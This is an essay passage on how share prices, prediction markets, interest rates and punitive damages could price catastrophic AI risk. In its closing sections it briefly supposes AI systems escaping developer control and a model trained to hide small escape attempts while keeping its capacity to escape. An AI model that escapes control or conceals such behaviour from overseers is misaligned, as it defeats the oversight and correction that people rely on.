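Share prices can quickly indicate which company was responsible for a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, and investigators did not publish their explanation until June. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the stock market's reaction in "The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market" (2003). Shares in the shuttle's four main contractors all fell within the hour. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which had made the booster rocket whose seals failed, was down almost 12%, while the other three were down only about 3%.

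Maloney and Mulherin estimated that Thiokol's market value fell by about $200 million, close to the accident's eventual cost to the company. They could not find out which traders had known what, or how their knowledge reached the price. This is a striking example of what Hayek described, but it is only one accident with four possible culprits. Thiokol was also the smallest of the four, so the same dollar loss would have been a larger percentage of its value.

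Market prices did not reflect the danger before the Challenger launch. The night before, Thiokol's own engineers had argued against launching, but investors had no way to learn this. Insurers and investors could be in the same position with AI if the relevant knowledge stays inside a developer.

Even without insurance, listed developers would still have reason to fear a sudden fall in their share price. But a share price can't fall below zero, however large the accident. It also reflects both danger and expected profit, so a reckless release that won many customers might raise it.

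### Why a bet on extinction cannot pay

A prediction market can price a specific disaster. Traders might buy a contract that pays $1 if AI causes more than $10 billion of damage within a year. Unlike a premium, the contract's price would not include an insurer's expenses.

Even so, such prices are unreliable for very small risks. Suppose the contract trades at 3 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is only 0.5%. The trader can bet against the disaster by paying 97 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. That would earn about 3% in a year, while a safe government bond might pay 4%, so the trader has no reason to bet. Unless the market pays interest on traders' money, a 3-cent price could reflect a risk of either 0.5% or 3%. Trout thinks prediction markets might eventually help governments price the cover they provide, but only after considerable work.

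Extinction cannot be priced this way. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its buyer, because nobody would be alive to collect. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, pays whenever its owner is alive. Someone who thinks extinction has a 50% chance and someone who thinks it has no chance would both treat that contract as a guaranteed dollar, so its price would be the same whatever traders believed.

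People can bet on the end of the world if the person who doubts it pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. If we ignore interest, the deal favors Yudkowsky when the chance of AI ending the world by then is above 50%. But the payment is in effect a loan, and lenders also charge for waiting and for the risk that the borrower won't repay.

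### Interest rates as a warning

If a private bet on extinction is a loan, fear of extinction might raise the interest rates on ordinary loans. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay, "AGI and the EMH". People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon, or if they expect AI to make them so rich that they will need the money less. Borrowers would therefore have to offer higher interest in both cases.

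A standard economic formula, with extinction added, gives the interest rate after inflation as

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* and *g* are both 1%, *γ* is 1 and *δ* is zero, the interest rate is 2%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5%. If AI instead raises growth to 10% a year, the rate becomes 11%.

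Long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates in the United States were below 2% when the essay appeared, so Chow and colleagues concluded that financial markets did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades. They supported the formula with evidence that countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates.

Investors who are more worried about AI than others can profit before a catastrophe, but only if the others become more worried in time. Suppose an investor bets against a 30-year government bond that makes a single payment at the end. If other investors' worry raises the interest rate from 2% to 5%, the bond loses about 58% of its value, and the investor makes a large profit. But an investor who is right about the danger and bets ten years too early may run out of money first, so worried investors may have little effect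 on the price.

Interest rates can also stay low if people respond to the danger by saving more, perhaps because they fear losing their jobs to AI or are very unsure about the future. Other reasons to save could push rates up. In "Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations" (2025), Caleb Maresca models households that compete to build up wealth because it will determine their share of the income from AI. This competition, rather than any expectation of dying, raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, because households will lend only at a high return.

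A newer paper, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025) by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines changes in interest rates instead of their level. Long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under a formula of this kind, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth, or come to think that extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited abundance were less likely. The study suggests that bond markets react to AI, but a fall in yields doesn't show which of these expectations changed. It also covers only a small number of releases, and a new model can disappoint investors who had expected something better.

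Interest rates are among the most visible prices, so they come close to being common knowledge. But they give any one developer almost no incentive to reduce risk. If a developer doubles the chance of extinction, everyone's borrowing costs might rise slightly, but the developer would pay no more than any other borrower with a similar loan.

### Making smaller accidents pay for larger ones

Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, has suggested a way to make developers pay for risking a disaster after which nobody could sue. In a 2024 paper on tort law (the law that lets victims sue for harm), Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses, when a smaller accident shows that the developer was also risking something much worse.

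Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of escaping its developer's control and doing $100 million of damage before someone stops it. It also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping and doing $10 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay for. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $10 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million the developer owes after the smaller accident. A 1% yearly chance of paying the extra $1 billion has the same expected cost of $10 million a year.

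If an insurer had to cover the whole award, its expected yearly loss would rise from $1 million to $11 million. An ordinary premium would then include a charge for a disaster too large for any insurance policy to cover. But many American states restrict insurance for punitive damages, so lawmakers might have to change those rules first.

Trout objects that courts would have to guess how strongly the smaller accident is connected to the larger one. In the example, a court that put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 10 million would add $100 million, and one that put it at 1 in 100,000 would add $10 billion. Trout expects such guesses to vary widely, and suspects that developers might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on safety research. Large awards might also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more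 times the victims' compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is ten times the compensation.

Weil's approach also works only if the same precautions prevent both accidents. A developer that improves its control over its models makes both less likely and can expect to pay less in punitive damages. But a developer could also train a model to stop making the small, visible escape attempts that lead to lawsuits, without changing what the model would do if it had a real chance to escape. The developer would then pay less even though the larger danger stayed the same.
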